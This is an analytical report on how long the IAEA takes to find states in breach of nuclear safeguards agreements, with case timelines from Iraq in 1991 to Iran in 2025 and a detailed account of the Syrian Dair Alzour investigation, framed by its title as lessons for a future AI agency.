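# How long the IAEA takes to find a state in noncompliance, and what the delays imply for an AI agency

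## How the IAEA decides that a state has broken its safeguards agreement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards agreement in September 2005, about two years after the agency's staff described the breaches in writing. It made the same finding about Syria in 2011, nearly four years after an air strike destroyed the undeclared reactor at Dair Alzour (also called Al Kibar).

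The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957 under a treaty called the Statute. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not use civilian nuclear material to make weapons. Most of this checking follows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which requires every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under such an agreement, the state declares its nuclear material and facilities and lets inspectors verify the declaration. A breach of the agreement is called noncompliance.

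### Who does what

The IAEA's permanent staff, the Secretariat, gathers the evidence. Its Department of Safeguards sends out inspectors and employs analysts who compare a state's declarations with satellite images, scientific publications and intelligence from other governments. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

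Irregularities are common, and most have mundane causes such as broken equipment. Trevor Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, describes how the IAEA handles those that persist. An inspector first tries to resolve the matter on the spot with the plant's operator. If that fails, the safeguards department raises it with the state's authorities. The Deputy Director General who heads the department then decides whether the case is credible enough to take to the Director General, which can be a close judgement. In the North Korean case of the early 1990s, the gap between the material that the state had reported and what inspectors initially found was 60 grams, less than the 100 grams that technically made a "discrepancy". Safeguards staff debated the matter at length before they told the Director General.

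The Director General heads the Secretariat and works under the control of the Board of Governors, which appoints him for four years with the approval of the General Conference of all member states. Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt held the post from 1997 to 2009, and Yukiya Amano of Japan held it from 2009 until his death in 2019. Rafael Grossi of Argentina took office in December 2019 and still led the agency in late November 2026, while running for UN Secretary-General, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN's top job* (2026).

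Before reporting to the Board, the Director General may call in the state's ambassador, write to a minister or fly to the capital. Findlay explains that the Director General prefers to settle a case quietly and at a low political level, because that spares the state embarrassment, and spares the agency too if its first judgement was wrong. If he does go to the Board, he may begin with an oral report. Teams of safeguards, legal and policy staff draft the written reports, as Olli Heinonen, a former head of the Department of Safeguards, describes in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a paper for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

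The Board decides whether the facts amount to noncompliance. It has 35 member states. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, chiefly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22, taking regional balance into account. Each governor represents a government, and the accused state may be a member. Iraq was on the Board in 1991 when it considered Iraq's case.

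The IAEA cannot physically stop a state from diverting nuclear material. Its own penalties are limited to withdrawing assistance and suspending membership rights. Economic sanctions and military force are decisions for the UN Security Council, which has 15 member states, five of them with a veto. The Council does not have to act on what the Board sends it, and for some years it did nothing about North Korea.

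### The chain of "shall" in Article XII.C

The Statute deals with all this in part of one paragraph, Article XII.C. In the text that the IAEA publishes, the steps are these:

1. The inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General".
2. The Director General "shall thereupon transmit the report to the Board of Governors".
3. The Board "shall call upon" the state "to remedy forthwith any non-compliance which it ...".
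4. The Board "shall report the non-compliance" to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
5. If the state fails to take "fully corrective action within a reasonable time", the Board "may" cut off assistance, call for the return of materials and equipment, or do both. Suspension from membership rights is also possible, by a two-thirds vote of the General Conference on the Board's recommendation.

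The most important decision is whether the Board finds a state in noncompliance. The Board must act on noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred", but the article doesn't require it to make a finding or to take up the question by any particular date, so a breach doesn't automatically reach the Security Council. The summary of the article in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* treats the last three steps as ones that can happen in sequence or at the same time.

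The article's drafters expected the agency to spend most of its time on nuclear projects with member states, which is why the text refers to a "recipient State". Only later did the IAEA and its members come to read it as covering every safeguards agreement. Article III.B.4 of the Statute provides a second way to bring a case to the Security Council. It requires the agency to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence, whether or not the agency has found noncompliance. Findlay thinks the agency could use this route when it has strong suspicions but no conclusive evidence.

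### "May" in the safeguards agreements

The agreements that states sign under the NPT are looser than the Statute. They all follow the IAEA's 1972 model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). Paragraphs 18 and 19 of the model cover what the Board can do when verification fails, but neither contains the word "non-compliance".

Under paragraph 18, the Board can call on a state to take an action "without delay" if it decides, on a report from the Director General, that the action is "essential and urgent" for verification. The Board can do this without first finding a breach, and even while the two sides are in a formal dispute over the agreement.

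Under paragraph 19, if the Board finds that the agency cannot confirm that all the state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, it "may" make the reports described in Article XII.C. It must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity to furnish the Board with any necessary reassurance".

The threshold for a finding is low, since the Board doesn't need proof that material went into a bomb and only has to be unable to rule it out. Even then, the Board may choose not to report the state. Before reporting, it must give the state reasonable opportunities to respond, and it is unclear how many are reasonable. The state can also insist that the Board consider any question about how to interpret or apply the agreement, and can take part in the discussion. It cannot appeal the Board's findings under paragraph 19, because paragraph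 22 exempts them from the arbitration that is available on request for most disputes.

Sources disagree on whether the Board must report a breach to the Security Council. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* treats "shall report" in the Statute as mandatory. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, agrees that "shall" is legally binding, but finds that the safeguards agreements allow flexibility where the Statute appears to make reporting automatic. The two texts can be read together if paragraph 19 of the safeguards agreements lets the Board choose whether to report a failure to verify, while Article XII.C of the Statute requires it to report a breach it has actually found.

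The Board has not acted as if that were the rule, at least on timing. It found Iran in noncompliance for a second time in June 2025 but did not vote to report the matter to the Security Council until September 2026 (The Express Tribune, 2026). Heinonen concludes in the UNIDIR paper that reporting is in practice at the Board's discretion.

### Special inspections and the Additional Protocol

Routine inspectors see only the records and agreed points in declared facilities. If the IAEA judges that information from the state and from routine visits is inadequate, paragraph 73 of the model agreement allows a special inspection, which can mean extra visits, access to other places, or both. Under paragraph 77, the agency must first consult the state, and it can enter additional places only "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the Board can declare access essential and urgent under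 paragraph 18, as it did with North Korea in February 1993. North Korea refused again, and on 1 April the Board found it in noncompliance.

An Additional Protocol is a voluntary supplement to a safeguards agreement, based on a model the IAEA adopted in 1997. A state that accepts one must supply more information, including about research that involves no nuclear material, and must open every part of its fuel cycle to inspectors, from mines to waste. According to the UNIDIR paper, none of the eight states whose breaches Directors General had reported to the Board by 2020 had a protocol in force at the time.

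### What the texts leave out

Neither the Statute nor the model agreement defines noncompliance, and the member states have never tried to agree on a definition. The Secretariat's glossary defines it as "a violation by a State of a safeguards agreement with the IAEA", but this definition has no legal status, and Findlay rightly calls it circular. The glossary's examples range from diverting nuclear material to breaking the rules on record-keeping.

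As a result, experts disagree on how many findings there have been. Findlay counted six up to 2015, and the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) also gives six. Heinonen lists four, because he puts Romania and Libya in a separate group of states that had already taken corrective measures. In Romania's case the Board passed no resolution, and its chair only took note of the Director General's report.

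The texts also set no standard of proof, so one governor may require near-certainty while another accepts strong suspicion. Since the evidence is seldom overwhelming, a governor who wants to put off the decision can nearly always ask for more.

"Thereupon" and "forthwith" imply haste, but no provision sets a number of days within which the inspectors must report, the Board must make its finding, or the case must reach the Security Council. The only time limit in Article XII.C gives the accused state "a reasonable time" to correct its breach. The model agreement does set deadlines for other steps. A state has 30 days to accept or reject a proposed inspector, and a party to an arbitration has 30 days to name its arbitrator before the other side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to do it.

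Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Findlay points out that governments know any strict procedure might one day apply to them, and that they worry about frivolous or malicious accusations. He would keep the flexibility, arguing that no definition will settle the marginal cases and that the agency needs room for diplomatic and technical solutions.

### The Board's calendar and its votes

The Board generally meets five times a year: in March, in June, twice in September (before and after the General Conference) and once near the end of the year. *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024), a guide from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), places the last meeting in December, but it can be earlier. For example, Grossi's opening statement to the Board in IAEA (2025) is dated 19 November.

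The Board can also meet whenever it likes, including in an extraordinary session for an urgent case. But in difficult cases, Findlay notes, the Board tends to ask the Director General for a fresh report at each regular meeting. Apart from the two in September, those meetings are about three months apart, so waiting for one more report usually delays a decision by about that long.

Each member of the Board has one vote, and none has a veto. Unless the Board decides otherwise, a simple majority of those present and voting is enough for everything except the budget, which takes a two-thirds majority. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, so a simple majority is 18 votes if all 35 members vote and 13 if only the minimum of 24 do.

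By a custom diplomats call the "Spirit of Vienna", the governors seek consensus even though the rules do not require it, and they vote only when they are sure they will not reach it. Some governors favor consensus because they doubt the evidence or want to give the state a chance to correct the problem. Others would rather keep a case in Vienna, where no one can veto a resolution, than refer it to an unpredictable Security Council. The votes that do take place have become more divided, with support for noncompliance findings falling steadily from Iraq in 1991 to Syria in 2011.

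In September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Iran's mission in Vienna objected, among other things, that the Board had adopted the resolution "nonconsensually", as The Express Tribune quotes it, although the Statute requires only a majority.

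## How long each finding took, from Iraq in 1991 to Iran in 2025

The rules set no deadline for a noncompliance finding, so only past cases show how long one takes. The two best-known figures, about two years for Iran and nearly four for Syria, are not comparable because they are counted from different kinds of events. The Iran count starts when the Secretariat described the breaches in writing, while the Syria count starts when Israel bombed the reactor, nine months before the Director General first raised the matter with the Board. Counted from the first public sign of trouble, the finding took 1,137 days for Iran and 1,372 for Syria. Counted from the Secretariat's full report on the breach, it took 684 days for Iran and 16 for Syria.

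### Three stages, and how to date them

The time splits into three stages. The evidence stage runs from the first sign of a breach to a Secretariat report that describes the breach. The decision stage runs from that report to the Board's noncompliance finding. The reporting stage runs from the finding to the Board's decision to report it to the Security Council.

Dating the stages takes some judgement, as Iran's case shows. *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012) recounts a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002 at which an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, described two secret nuclear sites. Several governments had been briefing the IAEA about possible undeclared work in Iran since the early 1990s, according to Findlay, but he thinks it took specific and public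 allegations for the agency to act. ElBaradei went to Iran in February 2003 and told the Board of his concerns in March. The first written report followed on 6 June 2003 and the full one on 10 November. The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 24 September 2005, 1,137 days after the press conference, 841 days after the first written report and 684 days after the full one.

The 684 days are the best measure of the decision stage because the Board relied on facts it had known for that long. Its resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), found that Iran's breaches "as detailed in GOV/2003/75" constituted noncompliance, and GOV/2003/75 is the report of 10 November 2003. The Board also cited a report of 2 September 2005, only 22 days old, but mainly to confirm the earlier one and to describe what Iran had corrected since.

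Other writers use different dates for Iran. VCDNP lists the finding under 2006, the year the Board reported it to the Security Council. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* counts more than three years of investigation before the Board made that report, while the Carnegie Endowment (2012) says the Board took more than two years to reach its decision. Both durations are correct, but they measure the time between different events.

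Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria on 6 September 2007. ElBaradei told the Board on 2 June 2008 that the agency had received information alleging that the building was a reactor. Inspectors visited the site that month, and the Secretariat sent the Board its first written report in November. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), dated 24 May, concluded that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in noncompliance on 9 June 2011, which was 1,372 days after the strike, 1,102 days after the Board first heard of the case and 16 days after the 2011 report.

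Syria's delay came almost entirely from the evidence stage, which took 1,356 of the 1,372 days, or 99 per cent. Iran's came mostly from the decision stage, which took 684 of 1,137 days, or 60 per cent. If Iran's decision stage is counted from the written report of June 2003, its share rises to 74 per cent.

The contrast would be weaker if Syria's decision stage started with the Secretariat's first written report on Syria, in November 2008, because the Board then had the case before it for about two and a half years. But the first report on Iran, in June 2003, already described things that Iran had failed to report, while in November 2008 the Secretariat had uranium particles from the Syrian site, which pointed to possible undeclared material, and no conclusion about the building. Still, the Secretariat partly controls where the boundary falls, since a cautious Director General who waits for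 stronger evidence lengthens the first stage and shortens the second. The Board was also divided over Syria in late 2008, according to the UNIDIR paper, so it might not have acted quickly even on a firmer report.

### All the cases side by side

The table covers the eight states whose breaches Directors General have reported to the Board since 1991, with Iran entered twice. The length of each stage is in calendar days unless marked otherwise. A zero in the last column means the Board made the finding and decided to report the case on the same day.

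| Case | First sign | Report setting out the breach | Finding | Evidence stage | Decision stage | Total to finding | Reporting stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 3 April 1991 | 16 July 1991 | 18 July 1991 | 104 | 2 | 106 | 0 |
| Romania | late April 1992 | 16 June 1992 (oral) | 17 June 1992 (chair's statement) | about 7 weeks | 1 | about 7 weeks | 0 |
| North Korea | 25 May 1992 | 25 February 1993 (Board demands access) | 1 April 1993 | 276 | 35 | 311 | 0 |
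| Libya | 19 December 2003 | 20 February 2004 | 10 March 2004 | 63 | 19 | 82 | 0 |
| Iran, first finding | 14 August 2002 | 10 November 2003 | 24 September 2005 | 453 | 684 | 1,137 | 133 |
| Syria | 6 September 2007 | 24 May 2011 | 9 June 2011 | 1,356 | 16 | 1,372 | 0 |
| Iran, second finding | 2019 | 31 May 2025 | 12 June 2025 | about 6 years | 12 | about 6 years | about 15 months |
| South Korea | August 2004 | 11 November 2004 | none (chair's summary, 26 November 2004) | about 3 months | 15, to the summary | – | – |
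| Egypt | 21 September 2004 | 14 February 2005 | none | 146 | – | – | – |

Iran is the only state whose reporting stage was long. The Board waited 133 days after its first finding to report Iran, until 4 February 2006, and about 15 months after its second.

Except for Iran's first finding, the decision stages were also similar in length, with Libya, Syria, Iran in 2025 and South Korea all taking between 12 and 19 days. This probably reflects the Board's calendar more than the time governors need to think, because the Secretariat sends out its reports shortly before a regular meeting. The Syrian report, for instance, carries the number of an item on the provisional agenda.

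The 12 days in 2025 are an especially poor measure of how long governments deliberated. On 21 November 2024 the Board had asked for a comprehensive report, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Secretariat delivered it 191 days later, so governments that wanted a finding had half a year to prepare for the vote. Francois Murphy reported for Reuters in June 2025 that the disputed issues dated back to 2019 and included uranium traces at undeclared sites that Iran had never credibly explained.

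### Iraq: two days, after a war

The IAEA's first noncompliance finding followed Iraq's military defeat in 1991. On 3 April, soon after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. The preamble already referred to reports that Iraq had tried to acquire material for a nuclear weapons programme. The Council bypassed the IAEA's Board and entrusted the nuclear inspections to the Director General, Hans Blix, because, Findlay explains, the United States in particular feared obstruction by Iraq and its supporters on the Board. According to the IAEA, Blix created a special Action Team on 15 April to do the work.

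The inspectors had wider powers than any safeguards agreement provides, but their first visit, in May, found little. One of them, David Kay, later recalled that the report on that visit would have been a bland statement that the team had seen everything and the Iraqis had nothing. The agency never issued the report, because the second inspection uncovered undeclared work related to nuclear weapons.

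Blix reported to the Board on 16 July that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. Two days later the Board voted 31 to 1 to find Iraq in noncompliance. Iraq voted against, and Cuba, Nigeria and Tunisia abstained. Findlay dates the vote to 15 July, but the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1992) gives 18 July. The IAEA's 1991 document of the same title gives 18 July as the date of the draft resolution, which the Security Council's five permanent members submitted jointly.

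The Board could move this fast partly because little depended on its vote. The Security Council had opened the case itself and imposed its demands three months earlier, so a report from the IAEA gave it no new information. After Blix sent a second report on 9 August, the Board took 34 days to conclude that there was evidence of further noncompliance, and it passed no new resolution.

### Romania: a breach that the state reported itself

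In late April 1992 Romania's new government asked the IAEA for a special inspection of its own country. Staff reorganising the nuclear research institute at Pitești had found signs of an experiment that Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime had never declared. In December 1985 scientists there had chemically separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium from a little nuclear fuel, a process called reprocessing. The IAEA's usual yardstick for a bomb's worth of plutonium is 8 kilograms, 80,000 times as much.

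Inspectors visited in early May and confirmed the government's account. Blix reported orally to the Board on 16 June and, according to Findlay, used the word "non-compliance". The next day the chair, Manuel Mondino of Argentina, took note of the report on the Board's behalf, thanked the new government and asked Blix to inform the Security Council "for information purposes". Some experts do not count this as a finding of noncompliance.

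No government had a reason to delay the finding, because the accused regime had fallen and its successor wanted the breach on record. ElBaradei, then one of Blix's advisers, later wrote that the new government's aim was to discredit Ceaușescu further. Routine safeguards had missed the experiment for more than six years, and Blix told the Board that they were never designed to detect such small quantities.

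### North Korea: 35 days after a demand for access

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off its safeguards agreement until 1992, more than four years past the treaty's deadline. It submitted its first declaration of nuclear material early, on 4 May 1992, and inspectors arrived on 25 May. The IAEA analysed the declared plutonium and found that the dates of irradiation did not match the declaration, which suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium on an occasion it had not admitted.

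For the rest of the year the Secretariat tried to resolve the matter quietly. It gave North Korea several opportunities in the autumn to explain the discrepancies. In December Blix asked for "visits" to two suspected waste sites, a milder term than "special inspection". The agency was willing to consider that North Korea, as an isolated state, might have misunderstood the rules.

After North Korea refused a formal special inspection too, Blix took the evidence to a closed meeting of the Board on 22 February 1993. The evidence included American satellite images of a trench running from the laboratory to an underground waste tank. The Board had never seen a member state's intelligence before. On 25 February it declared access to the sites "essential and urgent", without a dissenting vote. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. Blix submitted a written report of noncompliance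 on 31 March, and the Board made its finding the next day by 28 votes to 2 (China and Libya), with 4 abstentions.

The decision stage took 35 days if it starts with the February resolution and one day if it starts with the written report. The resolution is the fairer starting point because the governors had seen the evidence by then. The decision stage was fast by either count, but it took 276 days to get from the first inspection to the February resolution.

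The Board had made a specific, legally binding demand for access, and North Korea had refused. The Board could therefore decide within weeks whether the state had complied, without having to settle the difficult technical question of how much plutonium it had hidden or whether any had gone into a weapon.

### Libya: 82 days from confession to finding

On 19 December 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that his country would give up its weapons of mass destruction. The next day in Vienna, a Libyan delegation told ElBaradei that Libya had been working on uranium enrichment for more than a decade. Enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Libya had also obtained documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

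The announcement surprised the IAEA, but British and American officials had been negotiating with Libya for months, and their specialists had already toured more than ten sites. ElBaradei berated the two governments for keeping a serious breach from his agency. If the evidence stage is counted from when some member states knew of the breach, Libya's was months longer than the table shows. Syria's was also longer, because Israel knew enough to bomb the site before anyone had brought the allegation to the Board.

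ElBaradei visited Libya at the end of December, and a larger team followed on 20 January. His report of 20 February 2004 listed what Libya had failed to declare and called it a breach of the obligation to comply, without using the word "non-compliance". The Board did use the word on 10 March, 19 days after the report and 82 days after Gaddafi's announcement. In the same resolution it praised Libya's cooperation and asked for a report to the Security Council "for information purposes only", as it had for Romania.

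That formula mattered to Libya, which remembered Iraq and wanted to be sure no Council member would use the report to justify military action. Findlay adds that other governments hoped the mild treatment would encourage states such as Iran to cooperate. The Board can agree more easily on a finding that carries no penalty than on one that may lead to sanctions, so Libya's 19 days are a weak guide to how quickly it would act against a state that resists.

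### South Korea and Egypt: no finding at all

South Korea told the IAEA in August 2004 that some of its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring the work. They had produced about 200 milligrams. Inspectors then learned of older experiments, including work on separating plutonium in the early 1980s. ElBaradei called the failures to report "a matter of serious concern" in a statement to the Board on 13 September and again in his written report of 11 November. On 26 November, 15 days after the report, the Board's chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, repeated his phrase and said that the quantities were not significant. She closed the discussion without a resolution.

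Egypt's case began when safeguards staff in the Secretariat noticed scientific publications describing work that Egypt had not declared. The head of safeguards raised it with the Egyptian authorities on 21 September 2004, and ElBaradei reported to the Board on 14 February 2005. He described "repeated failures" to report material and facilities, some of them connected with work done 15 to 40 years earlier. The Board again responded only with a summary by the chair. The UNIDIR paper's table lists both cases under noncompliance conclusions, but the Board found neither state in noncompliance.

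Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the safeguards department at the time, thinks it should have. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* he calls them "effectively cases of non-compliance". He has pointed out that South Korea turned down IAEA requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003, which makes its 2004 confession look less spontaneous, and he suspects that politics influenced the outcome. South Korea had lobbied hard in Washington not to be classed with North Korea and Iran. ElBaradei, however, saw the outcome as proof that the Secretariat was right to treat breaches according to their gravity.

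The Board closed South Korea's case about as fast as it later made its finding on Syria. A short decision stage shows that the governors agreed on what to do, but not necessarily that they had examined the breach more closely or that it was serious.

### Confession, mandate or refusal

The Board made the four fast findings without having to decide a contested question about a hidden programme. Romania and Libya had confessed. The Security Council had already ordered the inspections in Iraq and presumed a breach. North Korea had openly refused access that the Board had formally demanded.

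This explains a good deal, but not Iran's first case. By November 2003 the Secretariat had set out the breaches in detail, and the Board later based its finding on that account. The UNIDIR paper notes that no member state openly challenged the Secretariat's technical findings in any of the eight cases. The Board evidently delayed its finding for 684 days mainly because of a dispute over what the finding would lead to.

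A refusal to cooperate does not always lead to a fast finding, either. Syria gave inspectors no substantive information about Dair Alzour after their only visit, in June 2008, yet the Board took three more years to find it in noncompliance. Unlike in North Korea, the IAEA never formally tested Syria's cooperation by requesting a special inspection. According to UNIDIR, the agency has requested one in only two of the eight cases, and in one of those Romania itself invited the inspection.

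The wording of the Secretariat's reports seems to matter less. Blix used the term "non-compliance" for Iraq, Romania and North Korea, but his successors have avoided it since 2003, as Findlay points out. Governors who want a finding can evidently make one without the term. After reports that avoided it, the Board took 19 days to make a finding on Libya, 16 on Syria and 684 to make its first on Iran.

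### How much nine cases can show

The seven findings from 1991 to 2025 show that the Board can go from a full report to a finding in about two weeks under the existing rules, and it has done so over the accused state's objections. The Board took 684 days to make its earlier finding against Iran, but the procedure did not require this, and in 2025 it made another finding against Iran under the same Statute in 12 days.

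The cases took 1, 2, 12, 16, 19, 35 and 684 days, which vary too much to give a typical duration. The average isn't close to any of them, and one more slow finding would change it a lot. It is also hard to tell which circumstance made a case fast, because several occurred together. Iraq, Romania and North Korea, for example, all fell within two years just after the Cold War, under one Director General, when the Board was much less divided than it later became. Findlay considers every case unique, and none followed the straight path that the Statute lays down.

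The sample also leaves out cases that never became formal. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt, and the Egyptian ambassador accused the agency of incompetence or ill will for mentioning it in public. ElBaradei threatened to give the Board a full account of Egypt's record. He received a conciliatory letter within days, and no special report to the Board followed. If the Secretariat regularly settles the easier cases this way, the cases that reach the Board are harder than average, and their durations overstate how long the IAEA usually takes to deal with a problem.

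There is probably a larger bias in the other direction, because every count in the table starts with the first sign of a breach, which may come years after the breach began. Romania's experiment was more than six years old when the new government reported it, and Libya had been pursuing enrichment for over a decade. South Korea's earliest undeclared experiment began in 1979, about 25 years before the IAEA learned of it. In all three cases, the concealment lasted far longer than the IAEA's response.

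## Getting the evidence: why Syria took nearly four years

Almost all of the delay in the Syrian case came during the evidence stage, the 1,356 days between the Israeli air strike and the Secretariat's report of 24 May 2011.

| Period | Days | What held the case up |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2007 to 24 April 2008 | 231 | The states with intelligence about the building did not share it with the IAEA |
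| 24 April to 23 June 2008 | 60 | The IAEA had to arrange a visit with Syria |
| 23 June to 19 November 2008 | 149 | Laboratories analysed samples, and Syria put off a second visit |
| 19 November 2008 to 24 May 2011 | 916 | Syria refused access, and the Secretariat kept asking without reaching a conclusion |

The last period makes up two thirds of the total. Syria's refusals explain most of it, but the IAEA is partly responsible because it had a stronger inspection power and never used it.

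### Intelligence that came seven months late

Construction at Dair Alzour began between April and August 2001, judging by satellite images the IAEA examined later. Chaim Braun of Stanford University points out in Nuclear Engineering International that Syria should have declared the project as soon as it decided to build, but it never did. After the strike, Syrian crews removed equipment, demolished what was left of the building and buried it. The first post-strike commercial satellite images the IAEA could obtain date from 24 October 2007, 48 days after the strike, and show large-scale clearing and levelling. ElBaradei found it "regrettable and indeed baffling" that no commercial images were available from the weeks in between, according to Scoop's *UN Nuclear Inspector Calls On Syria, Israel To Fully Cooperate*.

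The United States gave the IAEA its information on 24 April 2008, the same day it briefed members of Congress and told the public. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) alleged that Syria had been building a secret reactor capable of producing plutonium, with North Korean help. ElBaradei got the news by telephone, according to Ynet's *IAEA head slams US for holding back info on Syrian reactor*.

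ElBaradei deplored the late notice and said that Israel's use of force undermined "the due process of verification" (*Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, 2008). He told the Board on 2 June that both were "deeply regrettable" (UN News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief dispatches team to Syria*, 2008). Amano repeated the complaint in 2011, and the Board noted it in its resolution.

The late notice delayed the IAEA by at least 231 days. Whether evidence was also lost as a result depends on when the IAEA might otherwise have been told. After the American briefing, inspectors took 60 days to reach the site. At that pace, they would have arrived after the site was cleared even if the briefing had come on the day of the strike. They could have inspected the building only if intelligence had been shared before the strike and Syria had let them in.

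### One visit, in June 2008

On 2 May 2008, eight days after the briefing, the IAEA asked Syria for access to Dair Alzour and to three other locations that some member states had linked to it. Syria agreed on 31 May, but only to Dair Alzour.

The inspectors spent 23 June at the site. They could enter every building there, but the one in question no longer existed. Gregory Schulte, the American ambassador to the IAEA until June 2009, writes in *Uncovering Syria's Covert Reactor* (2010) that bulldozers had pushed much of a nearby hill over the remains and that a new building stood on top. Syria said the old one had been a missile-related military installation, but supplied no documents to support this. Satellite images of the three other locations showed landscaping and the removal of large containers shortly after the IAEA had asked to visit those sites.

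The inspectors took environmental samples to test for microscopic traces of nuclear material. Several laboratories found a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural (unenriched) uranium. The alleged reactor was of a type fueled by natural uranium. According to the Arms Control Association, a senior UN official said at a November 2008 briefing that such material "should not be there", but that the particles were so small that their purpose was hard to determine.

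Syria answered that the uranium had come from the Israeli missiles. It pointed out that one sample contained only three particles, and that four others taken within 30 metres contained none. The Secretariat judged from the particles' form and distribution that they had a "low probability" of coming from the munitions. Schulte adds that they were not depleted uranium, the kind some conventional weapons contain. Israel gave the agency no further information about this.

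The samples also included graphite and stainless steel, which a reactor of the alleged type would contain. But the graphite particles were too small to test for purity, and the steel also had non-nuclear uses. The laboratory results made Syria's account hard to believe but did not prove that the building was a reactor.

### Syria stops cooperating

The Secretariat proposed a second visit on 3 July 2008. Syria replied that it first had to make "the necessary arrangements", and then, in August, that any further steps would depend on the sample results. The IAEA sent the results on 22 October and asked for a meeting. On 11 November Syria wrote back with its missile explanation but did not agree to a visit.

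Syria later argued that its safeguards agreement did not oblige it to provide anything more, because Dair Alzour and the three other locations were military and non-nuclear. The Secretariat answered that safeguards agreements contain no exemption for military sites, and offered arrangements to protect Syria's secrets. In August 2009 the Secretariat reported that lack of access had "severely impeded" its work, and in November that it had made no progress.

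Syria did cooperate on a smaller matter, which may have made waiting seem worthwhile. In 2008 and 2009 inspectors found undeclared uranium particles at a research reactor near Damascus. Syria gave two explanations that did not fit the samples, then admitted to unreported experiments with tens of grams of material. On 1 April 2011 it let inspectors visit a related plant at Homs. The IAEA moved the matter to routine inspections in the same report that gave its conclusion on Dair Alzour.

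### From "cannot be excluded" to "very likely"

In its first written report, on 19 November 2008, the Secretariat said that the building's features resembled those of a reactor but that a non-nuclear purpose "cannot be excluded". By May 2011 it had concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, although no inspector had returned to Dair Alzour between the two reports. It based the new assessment on analysis of images, the samples and what inspectors had seen in 2008.

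Two member states had supplied images taken shortly after the strike, when the interior was exposed. Analysts could make out a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, shielding for heat exchangers and a pond for spent fuel. The dimensions were comparable to those of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which produces 25 megawatts of heat. The IAEA obtained its own radar image to check the states' pictures, and the two were consistent as far as the resolution allowed. Using photographs released by a member state, the analysts estimated the number of fuel channels at 843.

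Syria had more difficulty explaining the water supply. It said that the pumps on the river served a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometres away. Before the strike, however, pipes ran from the pumps to the building that was later destroyed and from there back to the river, but none connected the pumps to the treatment plant. After the strike, Syria connected the pumps to the plant and removed sections of the return pipe. A 25-megawatt reactor would have needed this much water, but a missile facility would not.

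The Secretariat noted in the report that absolute proof of compliance or noncompliance is impossible and that it must draw "reasonable" inferences from all the information it has. Mark Hibbs, a Carnegie Endowment analyst who followed the Board's meeting in Vienna, says in *The IAEA and Syria* (2011) that the agency told governments in May that its safeguards experts were virtually certain, and that cautious lawyers had added "very likely".

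The Secretariat might have been able to reach this conclusion sooner, since much of the evidence was old by 2011. The inspectors had seen the pumps in June 2008, the crucial images dated from 2007, and the first report compared the building's layout and pumping capacity with a reactor's. The US Mission to the UN in Vienna's cable on that report, *IAEA/Syria* (2008), had the subject line "multiple smoking guns".

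But the Secretariat had good reason to seek its own corroboration. The United States had gone to war in Iraq in 2003 on faulty intelligence about weapons programmes, and many member states distrusted findings that rested on American pictures. Checking such pictures against independent sources takes time and makes the result more credible, but it is hard to see why it should have taken two and a half years.

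### The special inspection that the IAEA never demanded

A special inspection would have turned the IAEA's requests into a legal demand. *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* (Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt, 2009) called the case the "textbook definition" of one that merited such an inspection.

They reasoned that as long as the requests were voluntary, Syria could stall the investigation permanently without penalty. If Syria refused a special inspection, however, the Board would have sufficient grounds to find it in noncompliance. The Board could then report the case to the Security Council for information only, and Council members could promise not to impose sanctions if Syria cooperated.

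Schulte made the same demand in January 2010. Heinonen, who had led the investigation until that August, made it in November in the Belfer Center's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*. According to Hibbs, the American government also pressed Amano to request a special inspection, but Amano did not.

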